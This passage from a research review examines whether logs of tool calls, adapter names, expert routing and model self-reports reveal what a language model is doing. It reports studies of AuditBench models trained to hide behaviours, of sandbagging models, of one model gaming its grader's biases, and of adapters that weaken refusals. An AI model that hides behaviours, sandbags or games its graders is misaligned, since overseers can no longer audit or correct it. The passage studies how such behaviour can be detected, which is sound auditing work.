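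Anand and Chattaraj ran eight models on 120 tasks, for 8,640 runs, a third of them without decoys. With decoys chosen to suit each task, the share of a model's tool calls that went to decoys, averaged over tasks, ranged from 0.010 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.378 for Llama 3.1 8B. The six commercial models called boastful decoys in 21.6% of the tasks that had one, decoys with a hidden login in 9.4%, and each of the other kinds in less than 3%. The two small open models called decoys of nearly every kind.

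Two further comparisons come close to showing what causes a choice. Anand and Chattaraj reworded the descriptions of three kinds of decoy to make their flaws less obvious, which for the boastful ones meant toning down the boasts, and kept the names and tasks the same. The rate at which GPT-4.1 chose the boastful decoys fell from 57.9% to 49.2%, which suggests that the wording of a description makes some difference. When the researchers offered all six kinds of decoy at once, the rate fell to 28.6%. The alternatives on offer seem to matter too, but this comparison is less well controlled because the boastful decoys also appeared in tasks that had not had them before. If the alternatives do matter, it is unfortunate that logs following OpenTelemetry's defaults leave out the list of tools.

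The method's 120 tasks are all templated and come from a single author, and the tools return made-up data. Preferring a tool described as more accurate isn't obviously a mistake when the user has no reason to avoid it. The method is also better at ruling explanations out than at confirming them. If a model picks a news tool that only has stories from 2023 when the user wants the latest news, the explanation that it chose the tool for being up to date can't be true. But if it picks the right tool, it may have done so for many different reasons.

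### From tools to adapters

Some of these studies used the same base models as the adapter systems. Gong and colleagues found a tool-call vector in Qwen3.5-9B, the model behind the 30-adapter library in Adaptive Minds. Sun and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.95 on Qwen3-32B, WeAct's base model. Llama 3.1 8B, which was the most susceptible to decoys, was the base model in the first version of Adaptive Minds.

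The findings about whether to call a tool probably carry over best, because these models load an adapter by writing a tool call, and their prompts contain similar instructions on how to format one. But Gong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B without reasoning before the call, whereas the model in the Adaptive Minds loop writes a thought first, which may change the decision. In WeAct, the active adapter issues its own release command, so the weights behind that decision differ from the base model's, and a vector from the base model might not work there.

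The concept of need is harder to apply to adapters than to calculators. A calculator reliably gives the right answer, so a model needs it whenever it can't do the calculation itself, but an adapter may be no better than the base model. The reasoning adapter that Shekar and Krishnan tried raised accuracy by 2 points on one mathematics test and lowered it by 2 points on another. Researchers studying need would therefore have to label each request by whether the adapter does better on it than the base model. A probe might still detect that the base model is about to fail. But the adapter's weights are not active when the model chooses, so the model's activations can reflect the adapter's quality only through the adapter's description or its earlier outputs in the conversation.

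A selector can make a reasonable choice that lowers accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the Adaptive Minds router sent 168 to an adapter trained to write out long reasoning. Accuracy with the Qwen2.5-7B base model fell from 33.8% to 13.1%, because the adapter's answers often weren't in the format the scoring required. Shekar and Krishnan call the choices sensible, and they were when judged by topic. The selector was, in Anand and Chattaraj's terms, insensitive to output format.

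The decoy method would be easy to use on adapters. Decoys with boastful or outdated descriptions would suit them, though decoys with missing keys or hidden logins make little sense here. An operator could list the same adapter twice, with a modest description and a boastful one, and shuffle the list between runs. Since the weights are identical, any consistent preference must come from the name or the description.

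None of this research applies directly to selectors that make no tool call. Lee and colleagues score adapters by the size or concentration of their output at one layer, and Dhasade and colleagues score tasks by their similarity to the request. Both methods select by score, so an engineer who logs the scores knows why one adapter ranked above another. The scores don't show which words in the request affected the ranking, but the engineer can test this by deleting words one at a time and rerunning the selector.

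## Does an adapter's name say what the adapter does?

What an adapter learns in training may be narrower or broader than its name suggests. Anyone who sees "legal" in a log will probably assume that the system drew on extra legal knowledge, but whether it did depends on what the adapter learned.

### What the legal adapter learned

The legal adapter produced the largest gain in Adaptive Minds. Shekar and Krishnan tested it on 100 clauses from LEDGAR, a collection of contract clauses sorted into 100 numbered types. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, got every clause wrong, but it got 84% right with the legal adapter.

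One clause concerned representations and warranties, the statements and assurances that parties give in a contract. The adapter gave the correct answer, 98. The base model answered "R-WRepWarranty", which is a fair description of the clause but not a number, so it scored nothing. None of its other answers fitted the required format either. Shekar and Krishnan conclude that the adapter learned the answer format and that the base model already had the relevant ability.

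This may be a slight overstatement. To answer "98", the adapter had to learn which number goes with which type of clause and tell similar types apart. The base model answered "E1" to a clause about employment duties, which doesn't show how well it understood the clause. Putting the numbered list of types in the base model's prompt would be a good check. If it then scored 70%, format would account for most of the gain.

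Other results in the paper show how much answer format can matter. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a newer base model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 28.4% with a strict limit on output length and 69.6% with a generous one. The system with adapters scored 70.6%, so the adapters seem to add either 42 points or one point, depending on which limit the base model had. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, the base model scored 0% with the strict limit and 33.3% with the generous one, while the system with adapters scored 74.0%. The looser limit doesn't explain the gain from 33.3% to 74.0%, so the system may have added some real legal skill, although Shekar and Krishnan warn that the adapters may have been trained on similar data.

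They also trained four adapters on worked reasoning in medicine, finance, science and general topics. On MedQA, the medical adapter scored 75.0% and the finance adapter 75.4%. If a log had correctly named the medical adapter for one of these questions, the choice would have looked sensible, but the finance adapter would have done just as well. The finance adapter did better than the others on finance questions, but its score of 70.0%, against 66.0% for the base model, was a difference of six answers on a 150-question test.

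### When a suitable adapter lowers the score

Answer format also explains the fall from 33.8% to 13.1% on GPQA Diamond, where the router sent most of the science questions to a reasoning adapter. The scoring only accepts a letter inside a special box command, and the adapter had learned to write several paragraphs of reasoning instead of a clean final answer. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and an adapter that was only bad at science should not do much worse than that.

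In the multi-step loop, where the base model writes the final answer, accuracy was 32.5% on 80 of the questions, close to the base model's score. With Qwen3.5-9B as the base model, accuracy was 28.8% with or without routing. So the effect of sending science questions to a specialist depended on the base model and on which model wrote the final answer. An engineer couldn't have predicted that effect from the word "reasoning".

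### Evidence that the names are informative

Shekar and Krishnan also ran adapters on tests outside their own fields. In seven of the nine pairings they report, the adapter gave almost no gain. This is good evidence that the names are not arbitrary, because if the adapters had all learned some general habit, such as giving short structured answers, each would have helped on many of the tests.

The two exceptions involve similar notation. The adapter for Bash, a language for shell commands, beat the regular-expression adapter on regular expressions, probably because its training data included many commands that contain them. The SQL adapter matched the Mermaid adapter at writing Mermaid, a language for describing diagrams in text.

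The results are weaker evidence about whether the adapters learned their subjects. The scoring is strict about format, so an adapter that has learned to reply with LEDGAR numbers will get no credit on database queries, however much it knows about databases. We would see the same lack of off-domain gains if every adapter had learned only a format. "LEDGAR clause numbers" might be a more accurate name for the legal adapter than "legal", and it would be much less likely to make a user trust the system's legal advice.

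### Two invented languages

Ge's August 2026 experiment on adapter switching avoids some of these problems because the skills were new to the base model. Ge invented a data format, Fauxjson, and a programming language, Fauxthon, by swapping around the symbols and keywords of JSON and Python. For example, an opening brace might become a closing brace, a closing brace a colon, and a colon an opening brace. The tasks are logically easy, but a model has to override its strong tendency to follow the usual rules of JSON and Python.

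In each task, the model translated a file into JSON or Fauxjson, then wrote a program in Python or Fauxthon to process the data. Each of the four combinations of format and language had 50 tasks. The model passed a task only if the translated file was correct and the program gave the right result on ten inputs, nine of which it hadn't seen. Ge trained one adapter on 20,000 Fauxjson translations, another on 20,000 Fauxthon exercises, and a "fused" adapter on both sets.

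In simple tests of one skill at a time, the Fauxjson and Fauxthon adapters each succeeded only at the skill they were named for. The Fauxjson adapter got 23 of 50 translations right but passed none of the 500 Fauxthon program tests. The Fauxthon adapter passed 290 of the program tests but got no translations right. The base model scored zero on both, and the fused adapter did best on both, with 44 correct translations and 360 program tests passed.

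The full tasks went very differently. The table gives the number of passes out of 50.

| Condition | JSON and Python | Fauxjson and Python | JSON and Fauxthon | Fauxjson and Fauxthon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no adapter | 42 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Fauxjson adapter throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fauxthon adapter throughout | 19 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Fused adapter throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrow (routes each token) | 41 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
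| Specialists called as subagents | 38 | 2 | 19 | 0 |
| Rule based on file extension | 45 | 18 | 30 | 8 |
| Model switches adapters itself | 45 | 37 | 30 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, for reference | 49 | 8 | 16 | 2 |

On the tasks with Fauxjson and Python, the rule used the Fauxjson adapter to write the data file and no adapter to write the Python program. It passed 18 tasks. The model passed 37 when it chose the adapter itself, because it also used the Fauxjson adapter to write the Python. Ge doesn't explain why this worked. Presumably the program had to read a Fauxjson file, and an adapter trained on thousands of Fauxjson examples was better at getting the swapped symbols right.

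The Fauxjson adapter was the better choice while the model wrote Python, though an auditor who saw it active there would probably have reported a routing error. But when Fauxjson was active from start to finish, the model failed all 200 tasks, including the ordinary JSON and Python tasks, most of which the base model passed. The adapter could more than double the number of tasks passed or reduce it to zero, depending on which steps it was active for.

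Adapters can also impair a model in ways that their names don't suggest. With the Fauxthon adapter active, the model passed only 7.3% of problems on HumanEval+, a test of ordinary Python. The fused adapter scored 3.7%, and Ge's reading of its transcripts suggests that it had lost the ability to use Python and JSON.

Knowing what each adapter does alone was not enough to predict how well they would work together. The model passed 37 of 50 tasks with Fauxjson and 30 of 50 with Fauxthon. If the two steps were independent, it should have passed about 22 of the tasks that needed both (37/50 × 30/50 ≈ 22/50), but it passed only four. The rule came closer to its predicted score, passing eight tasks against a predicted 11.

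Ge used one base model, one training run and one attempt per task. The difference between 37 and 18 passes is too large to be chance, but the difference between four and eight could easily be. The single-skill tests may also make the skills look more neatly divided than they were. The base model failed every single-skill Fauxthon test but passed 22 of the full tasks with JSON and Fauxthon, perhaps because it had up to 20 turns to correct its mistakes.

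### Parts that nobody named

Ge at least knew what each adapter had trained on. In a mixture-of-experts model, the parts also specialise, but nobody decides in advance what each one is for. A layer of such a model contains N separate networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If x is the token's list of activations, the router multiplies it by a matrix W_r to get one score per expert, h = W_r x. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

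gᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ) / (exp(h₁) + … + exp(h_N))

The layer runs only the k experts with the largest shares, and its output is the sum of their outputs, each multiplied by its share:

y = Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Suppose three experts have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their shares are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If k is 2, the layer runs the first two and outputs 0.67E₁(x) + 0.24E₂(x). In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, each of these layers has 32 experts and uses four per token.

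A log could record these choices exactly, but "expert 7" would mean little without a description of what that expert does. Many people have hoped that each expert would handle one subject, such as medicine or mathematics. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, tested this idea against the alternative that each expert handles a collection of unrelated topics.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a short list of active features, each ideally standing for one concept. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. A language model described each feature, and the researchers grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

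If an expert covered a single domain, its 20 features would all fall into one cluster. Twenty features assigned at random to 50 equal clusters would fall into about 16.6 of them, since each cluster would have a (49/50)²⁰, or 67%, chance of getting none. The average was 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B, a smaller open model. One expert responded both to C/C++ preprocessor directives and to spices and herbs.

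Neither benchmark is exact. An expert in medicine might have features for anatomy, diseases and surgery that fall into three clusters, so a count above one doesn't rule out a broad domain. If some clusters are much bigger than others, random features would fall into fewer than 16.6 clusters, and the experts would be closer to random than they appear. An average of 11 is still hard to reconcile with one domain per expert, especially given examples like the spices.

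Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Training also usually penalises a router for overusing some experts. If a batch of training text covers only a few topics, the router has to spread each topic over many experts to keep them all in use.

They then had a language model write a description of each expert that covered its many topics, and tested whether another model could use it to predict when the router would choose that expert. They scored the predictions by F1, which is high only if the predictions find most of the true cases with few false alarms. The descriptions scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. Lists of each expert's most common tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34, and always predicting "yes" would score 0.26. Even these long descriptions only roughly predicted when an expert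 would be active, and a one-word name would presumably do worse.

### Some experts do have one topic

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Its models have 8,192 very small experts, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction back. To see what an expert writes, Ternovtsii and Bilak found the ten words whose probabilities it raises most. For about 15% of the experts, the ten words came from one clear category. One expert's words included "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another's included "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome".

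They also tested whether these labels predict what the experts do. When they pushed the router towards an expert for words about time, the probability of such words rose by a median of 321% across 44 prompts. When they blocked an expert for places, the probability of place words fell by 23%, while blocking a random expert had no effect. Rewriting a place expert's output cut place words by 46% and left unrelated prompts unchanged. Because these are interventions, they are much better evidence for a label than a list of words is.

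Some labels did not pass the test, since blocking the experts labelled for numbers and for discourse words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, apparently because the router rarely chose them on the test prompts. Ternovtsii and Bilak also judged that 65% of the experts were moderately mixed in topic and that 12% mostly collected common words and fragments of formatting. Their models had at most 84 million weights and were trained only on Wikipedia text, so the results may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

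The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Lasy and colleagues studied what makes the router choose an expert, whereas Ternovtsii and Bilak labelled experts by what they output. An expert could respond to many kinds of text and still have a consistent effect on the output. The number of experts also matters, because experts in a layer of 1,024 can be more specialised than those in a layer of 32. Lasy and colleagues accept that some experts favour, say, Spanish text, but point out that such an expert will have many other roles.

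Naming an adapter "SQL" could mean that the selector picks it for database questions, that it was trained on SQL, or that it makes the model write SQL. A system's designers can guarantee only that it was trained on SQL.

### Why adapters should be easier to label

An adapter is in some ways easier to name than an expert. Somebody chose its training data, usually with one purpose in mind, so there is a fact about what it was for. Adapters also don't have to cover every kind of text, because the base model can handle whatever they leave out. The experts in a layer must together cover everything the model reads, and there are far more topics than experts, so each expert has to take on several.

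*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) also provides some direct evidence. It found that training a model on a narrow domain strongly biases its activations, and that researchers can use simple tools to identify the domain from these biases. This finding applies best to an adapter trained on one kind of document, and probably applies less to an adapter for "general conversation".

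An adapter with a clear purpose can still learn more than one thing. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) examines an adapter trained for reasoning. In a rank-1 adapter, the matrix A reduces the activations to a single number, so researchers can check which tokens make that number large. The paper shows one direction that responds to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables in mathematics, and a third to the numbering of positions in molecules. These examples are hand-picked, but they show that "reasoning" can cover quite specific and unrelated habits.

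Adapters can also have unintended effects. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) downloaded 213 fine-tuned models, often trained on tasks unrelated to safety, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They tested each on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and compared its compliance with the base model's. In their tests on new adapters, the most common result was apparently "largely unchanged", at 65% of cases with one base model and 54% with another. In the remaining cases, the adapter had made the model safer or riskier. A customer-support adapter that weakens refusals is still accurately named, but anyone auditing the system would want to know about the change.

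### Training a model to describe its adapter

If the name is not enough, researchers can train the model to describe what it has learned. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) took many fine-tuned versions of one base model and trained an extra adapter that makes each version answer questions such as "What topic have you been trained on?" In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to larger models and a wider range of behaviours.

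They first trained hundreds of versions of a base model, each with a known behaviour, such as downplaying fire risks or adding mistakes when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one introspection adapter across all of them. With it attached to version i, an adapted matrix computes

h = Wx + ΔWᵢx + ΔW_A x

ΔWᵢ is the correction that gives version i its behaviour, and ΔW_A is the introspection adapter. Training changes only ΔW_A and rewards the correct description of each behaviour. Because ΔW_A is the same for every version, it can produce the right description for each one only by using the effects of ΔWᵢ. A second stage of training rewards accurate descriptions over invented ones.

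The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or promoting a country's interests, that they had been trained not to admit to. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. When the investigator could use the introspection adapter, at least one guess was right in 59% of runs. The figure was 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best tool that looks at a model's internals.

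Ten guesses is a generous allowance, and the false alarms are a bigger problem. Shenoy and colleagues tested two models that were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests. With the introspection adapter attached, 33.0% of the models' answers mentioned something like sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of the answers from comparable models that weren't sandbagging. If one adapter in ten in a library were sandbagging, about four out of five such claims would be false at these rates. When a model has none of the behaviours the introspection adapter was trained on, the adapter still tends to make it report one of them.

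The descriptions may also leave out the most important part. One model had learned to exploit the biases of the automated system that graded it, and had developed 52 habits as a result. With the introspection adapter, the model's descriptions of itself covered 16 of these habits, up from two, but never mentioned the aim of getting high grades. Other models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The investigators' tool detected the compliance with harmful requests in seven of nine cases but missed the cipher in all of them.

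An introspection adapter may also work less well on adapters that were trained differently from the ones in its training set. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that an introspection adapter quickly memorises its training models. They created extra training examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models and combining their descriptions. On AuditBench, this raised the share of correct answers by 4.7 points, from about 15% to about 20%. On the hardest quarter of the benchmark, the share rose by 0.36 points and stayed below 10%. These figures count single answers from a 14-billion-weight model, so they aren't comparable with the 59%.

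The same method did much better on adapters for ordinary language tasks, such as translating from Gujarati to Marathi, which are closer to what a library would contain. When the introspector had learned from rank-64 adapters, its descriptions of new ones had a mean score of 4.8 out of 5, compared with 4.6 without the averaging. But for every test adapter, the training set included another adapter trained on different examples of the same task, so the introspector only had to recognise a familiar task. That would help an operator check whether an adapter matches a known label, but the test gives little evidence that the method can describe an adapter for a new task.

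All of these tools show what a model learned in training, but they don't show whether it can detect its own current state, such as which adapter is active.

### Reading the weights directly

*LoRAcles* (2026) trains a language model, called a LoRAcle, that takes an adapter's weights as input and answers questions about them, without running the adapted model. The method breaks each correction down into its most important directions and inserts these into the LoRAcle's activations as if they were tokens in a prompt. The training sets contain up to 100,000 adapters, each trained on a small set of documents and paired with questions about those documents, so nobody has to invent thousands of behaviours.

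A simple control suggests that this works at least partly as intended. *LoRAcle*, the documentation for one version, reports how well that version predicted the correct answers for 181 new fine-tuned models. Its average loss (lower is better) was 1.80 with the right weights, 2.49 with random numbers and 2.68 with the weights of a different model. If the LoRAcle had ignored the weights and guessed typical answers, all three losses would have been about the same. The wrong model's weights raised the loss more than random numbers did, presumably because they led the LoRAcle to describe the wrong model.

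Its accuracy is still limited. *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)* reports that another version scores 48.2% on AuditBench if one correct answer out of six is enough, but only 13.1% for a single answer. According to the same page, grading against loosely worded descriptions raises scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. *LoRAcles* reports the best results so far on AuditBench, but says that the method often invents things and picks up only the most obvious changes. The version documented in *LoRAcle* is reliable about topics but sometimes attaches a fact to the wrong name. An operator could reasonably use it to check whether a "medical" adapter was trained on medical text, but not to find out which drug doses the adapter learned.

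For unintended changes, simpler methods may be good enough. Yoshida and colleagues trained introspection adapters to report whether each adapter they had downloaded made the model safer, riskier or neither. The standard introspection adapter was right 71.6% of the time on new adapters for Qwen3-14B with familiar categories of harm. A probe on the model's activations was right 66.4% of the time, and always giving the most common answer was right 64.6% of the time. When the harm categories were also new, the standard design fell to 47.0%, slightly below the 48.4% for the most common answer, and an improved design reached 56.3%. The adapted models did worse than random guessing when asked directly without special training.

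*W2T* (2026), which also analyses adapter weights, recommends treating such tools as aids rather than final judgments about what a model can do or how safe it is. An operator with 30 adapters can do better by running the harmful requests on each one to see which weaken the model's refusals. Tools that read weights or produce descriptions are more useful when there are thousands of adapters, or when nobody knows which behaviour to test for.

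## Can a model tell which adapter is active in it?

An operator could skip these tools and ask the adapted model which adapter is active. Suppose the model has just answered a question about a database with the SQL adapter active, and it correctly names that adapter. It could have done so by reading the conversation, by guessing from the question or its own answer, or by detecting something about its internal state.

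### Reading, guessing and sensing

As in WeAct, the model in Ge's system could read which adapter was active in its own tool calls, and Ge did not ask it to name the adapter.

A model can guess its active adapter from the question almost as easily. If the selector usually sends database questions to the SQL adapter, "SQL" is a good guess for any database question. A model can also guess from what it has just written. A reply full of swapped braces and colons points to Ge's Fauxjson adapter, but the medical and finance reasoning adapters in Adaptive Minds may produce similar text.

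The evidence on whether models recognise their own writing is mixed. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models tried to name which of ten models had written a text. They were right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing, and only four or five of them ever named themselves. But *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could distinguish its own writing from that of people and other models with very high accuracy, often from a sentence or two. The model may have been recognising a style, which an outside reader could also learn to do.

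Researchers could test for sensing directly by loading adapters at random, leaving no trace of the choice in the text, and asking the model which one is active before it writes anything else. No published study appears to have done this. *Latent Introspection* (2026) changed a model's activations, not its weights. One of its prompts says that a researcher may have used fine-tuned weights on an earlier message and asks whether the model detects this. The paper labels this prompt "incorrect target", apparently because the weights hadn't been changed. Research on introspection adapters doesn't provide a direct test either.

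The direct test should use adapters whose training data never mention their names. An operator could include the sentence "I am the SQL adapter" in the SQL adapter's training data, and the model would then give the right name with no clue in the text. This could help reveal that someone had put a different file under the old name, because the trained name would move with the weights. But an adapter trained on that sentence and no SQL would give the same answer.

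### Asking ChatGPT which model is active

In September 2025, OpenAI was testing a system that can switch ChatGPT to a different model mid-conversation when the subject becomes sensitive or emotional. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system decides message by message, that any switch is temporary, and that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

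The system switches between whole models, not adapters, but the user's question is much the same. Turley's statement does not explain how ChatGPT gets the answer. The software could put the active model's name in the hidden instructions, which would make the answer about as reliable as a selection record. Without such help, models are bad at identifying themselves. *CAPTA* (2026) asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each, and only 20 of the 250 answers (8%) gave the exact model. All 20 came from two models, Gemini-3.7-Flash and MiniMax-M3. Another 35.6% of answers named the wrong model, usually one from a different company. These tests used programming interfaces, not consumer apps, so the figures don't show how often ChatGPT is wrong. Nobody seems to have published a test of Turley's promise.

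A true answer could still mislead. Suppose a user receives an unusually careful reply to an upsetting message and asks which model is active. That question isn't emotional, so the system may send it to the default model, which truthfully names itself. The user would wrongly assume that the default model had written the careful reply. The default model could not correct the mistake from memory. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that the intermediate results a model stores during a conversation are usable only by that model, so another model has to compute its own from the text.

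In the multi-step mode of Adaptive Minds, the base model writes the final reply, so "none" would be a true but unhelpful answer if the user asked which adapter was active. Systems that reprocess the history after switching adapters also erase any internal trace of the previous one. Ge mentions that software can now reuse stored results across adapters, which might preserve some of those traces.

### Concept injection

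The best-known evidence that models can sense anything about their internal states comes from Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which tested Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey first made a vector for each of 50 words. For "dust", this meant recording the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one. In some runs, software added the vector to the activations at one layer during the end of the prompt and the model's answer:

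h′ = h + sv

Here h stands for the original activations, v for the concept vector, and s for the injection strength. The prompt is the same with and without an injection, so it contains no clue about whether one occurred.

Claude Opus 4.1 identified the injected concept in about 20% of runs at the best strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. A successful reply had to be coherent, report an injected thought, and name the concept before mentioning the word in passing. Some replies failed even though the injection affected them. With "ocean" injected, for example, the model denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In 100 runs without an injection, none of the ordinary Claude models gave a false alarm. A reported detection from Opus 4.1 is therefore good evidence of an injection, but a denial is much weaker evidence that there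 was none.

One objection is that the vectors simply push the model towards saying yes. Lindsey checked this by injecting them during unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, and found no increase in yes answers from Opus 4.1. The objection seems right for small models. Hahami and Sinha's *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made small models say yes whatever the question was. The effect on the detection question correlated almost perfectly (0.999) with the effect on factual questions whose answer is no.

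Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness, and they apply well to adapters. The first three are accuracy, grounding and internality. Accuracy requires the model to name the right adapter. Grounding requires the answer to depend causally on the adapter, so that changing the adapter would change the answer. Internality rules out a model that infers its adapter from its own output, for example by seeing that it is writing SQL.

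The fourth criterion is that the model must represent the fact about its own state before putting it into words. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this, and it would be hard to establish with adapters because an SQL adapter probably makes the word "SQL" more likely in all sorts of answers. If the model says "SQL" when asked about its adapter, researchers should check whether it also says "SQL" when asked for its favourite language.

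Another of Lindsey's experiments is a bit closer to normal use. When researchers put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply, the model usually said afterwards that the word was an accident. If they also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model was more likely to say it had meant to use the word. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a similar effect in Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers let the model answer an open-ended question, then replaced its stored results for the question with those from a more specific one. Even when they did this after the answer was complete, the model became more likely to say that someone else had written the start of it, so its judgement did not depend only on the text.

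### An altered prompt can look like an altered activation

In Lindsey's main test, a run has either an injection or nothing unusual, so a model that only registers that something is odd would do as well as one that detects a change to its activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) therefore added runs in which they left the activations unchanged but used an odd prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with some concept.

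The researchers used open models because Claude's weights are not public. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B behaved much like Claude on the original test, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But they frequently reported an injection when only the prompt was odd. The researchers then asked the models to choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and no change. Llama did about as well as chance and answered "altered activations" too often, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had changed. Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced Claude's results on the original test but also failed the three-way test.

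Singh and colleagues conclude that success on the original test doesn't establish introspection, but they don't conclude that models are incapable of it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) accept that models may be detecting anomalies, but argue that this counts as introspection if the report depends on the internal change in the right way. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. For adapters, the three-way test is the relevant one, because a user who writes "answer everything in SQL" may put the base model in a state much like the one the SQL adapter produces. A model that can't distinguish the two can't reliably name its adapter, whether or not we call its ability introspection.

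Singh and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment that labelled sentences by how a model's activations responded to them. After seeing some examples, the model could predict the labels of new sentences, which looked like knowledge of its own activations. But simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than always giving the most common label. A test of adapters would similarly have to give database questions to the medical adapter and medical questions to the SQL adapter, so that the question doesn't reveal which adapter is active.

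### Sham runs, observers and d′

Ferrara (2026) ran a much larger test in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, using eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights. Each run starts with a question from a standard benchmark, such as a school arithmetic problem. Software alters some of the model's activations, and the model is then asked whether its computation changed.

The first control is a sham run, in which the software changes nothing and the model gets the same question. This catches models that always report a change. The second is a random change, ideally one that disturbs the output as much as the real one does. The third is a text-only observer, an unaltered copy of the model that sees only the visible text and judges whether the first model was altered. If the observer does just as well, the first model's report contains no information beyond what the visible text reveals.

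Ferrara scores the reports with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure from research on human perception:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of altered runs in which the model reports a change, and F is the share of sham runs in which it does. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model that reports a change in 84% of altered runs and 16% of sham runs has a d′ of about 2. A model that always says yes detects every change, but its d′ is 0 because H and F are equal, and the same is true of a model that always says no. When H and F are both 100%, the software first lowers them slightly, because z of 100% is infinite.

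The table shows the results for all eight models, each asked straight after the change. A pair is one altered run and one sham run, both with a usable answer from the model.

| Model | Pairs | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 10 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| Mistral-7B | 74 | 0.37 | 0.527 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | −0.09 | 0.482 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88 | 0.53 | 0.511 |
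| GLM-4-9B | 86 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| Phi-4 | 88 | −0.07 | 0.489 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 12 | −0.43 | 0.417 |

Over all 508 pairs, d′ was 0.0000. Gemma's d′ was 0.53, but its AUROC of 0.511 corresponds to only about two more yes answers in 88 pairs. Mistral said yes in 95% of altered runs and 90% of sham runs. Two of the models gave too few usable answers for their results to mean much.

Ferrara tested Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B much more heavily, using 11,216 pairs in total. Their combined AUROC was 0.5007, which means the models reported a change only 0.14 percentage points more often when there was one than when there wasn't. The sample is large enough to rule out an AUROC above about 0.5015. In further runs on three models, Ferrara altered other parts of the network at six depths, and the reports were still no better than chance.

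The models' activations still showed whether a run had been altered. A linear probe on the activations at the altered layer distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, where chance is 50%. In later layers, just before the models write their answers, the probes classified all 48 test cases correctly. Qwen always answered that nothing had happened, but its stated confidence averaged 0.62 in altered runs and 0.86 in sham runs, and distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.647.

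Ferrara then trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen on 400 altered and 400 sham examples. With this adapter, the model correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs in a test with new directions of change (d′ = 5.15, AUROC about 1.0). This shows that the test can detect the ability when it exists, and that a small adapter can teach it, but only for one narrow kind of change at one layer, which is the kind the adapter was trained on.

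The controls are weaker than they sound. Only Qwen2.5-7B got a random change whose effect on the output closely matched that of the real one. The text-only observer had little to read in the main test, because the altered model had not written anything yet. These problems would matter more if the result were positive, but the models didn't even pass the sham test.

### Changes that models can locate

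Other experiments make Ferrara's result look less general. Zou and colleagues showed models ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the models to identify the altered word. On average, Qwen3-4B correctly located 54% of the injections, Llama-3.1-8B 44% and Gemma-3-12B 66%, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers used only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so these figures are higher than randomly chosen concepts would give. Llama also named a word in 37% of runs with no injection.

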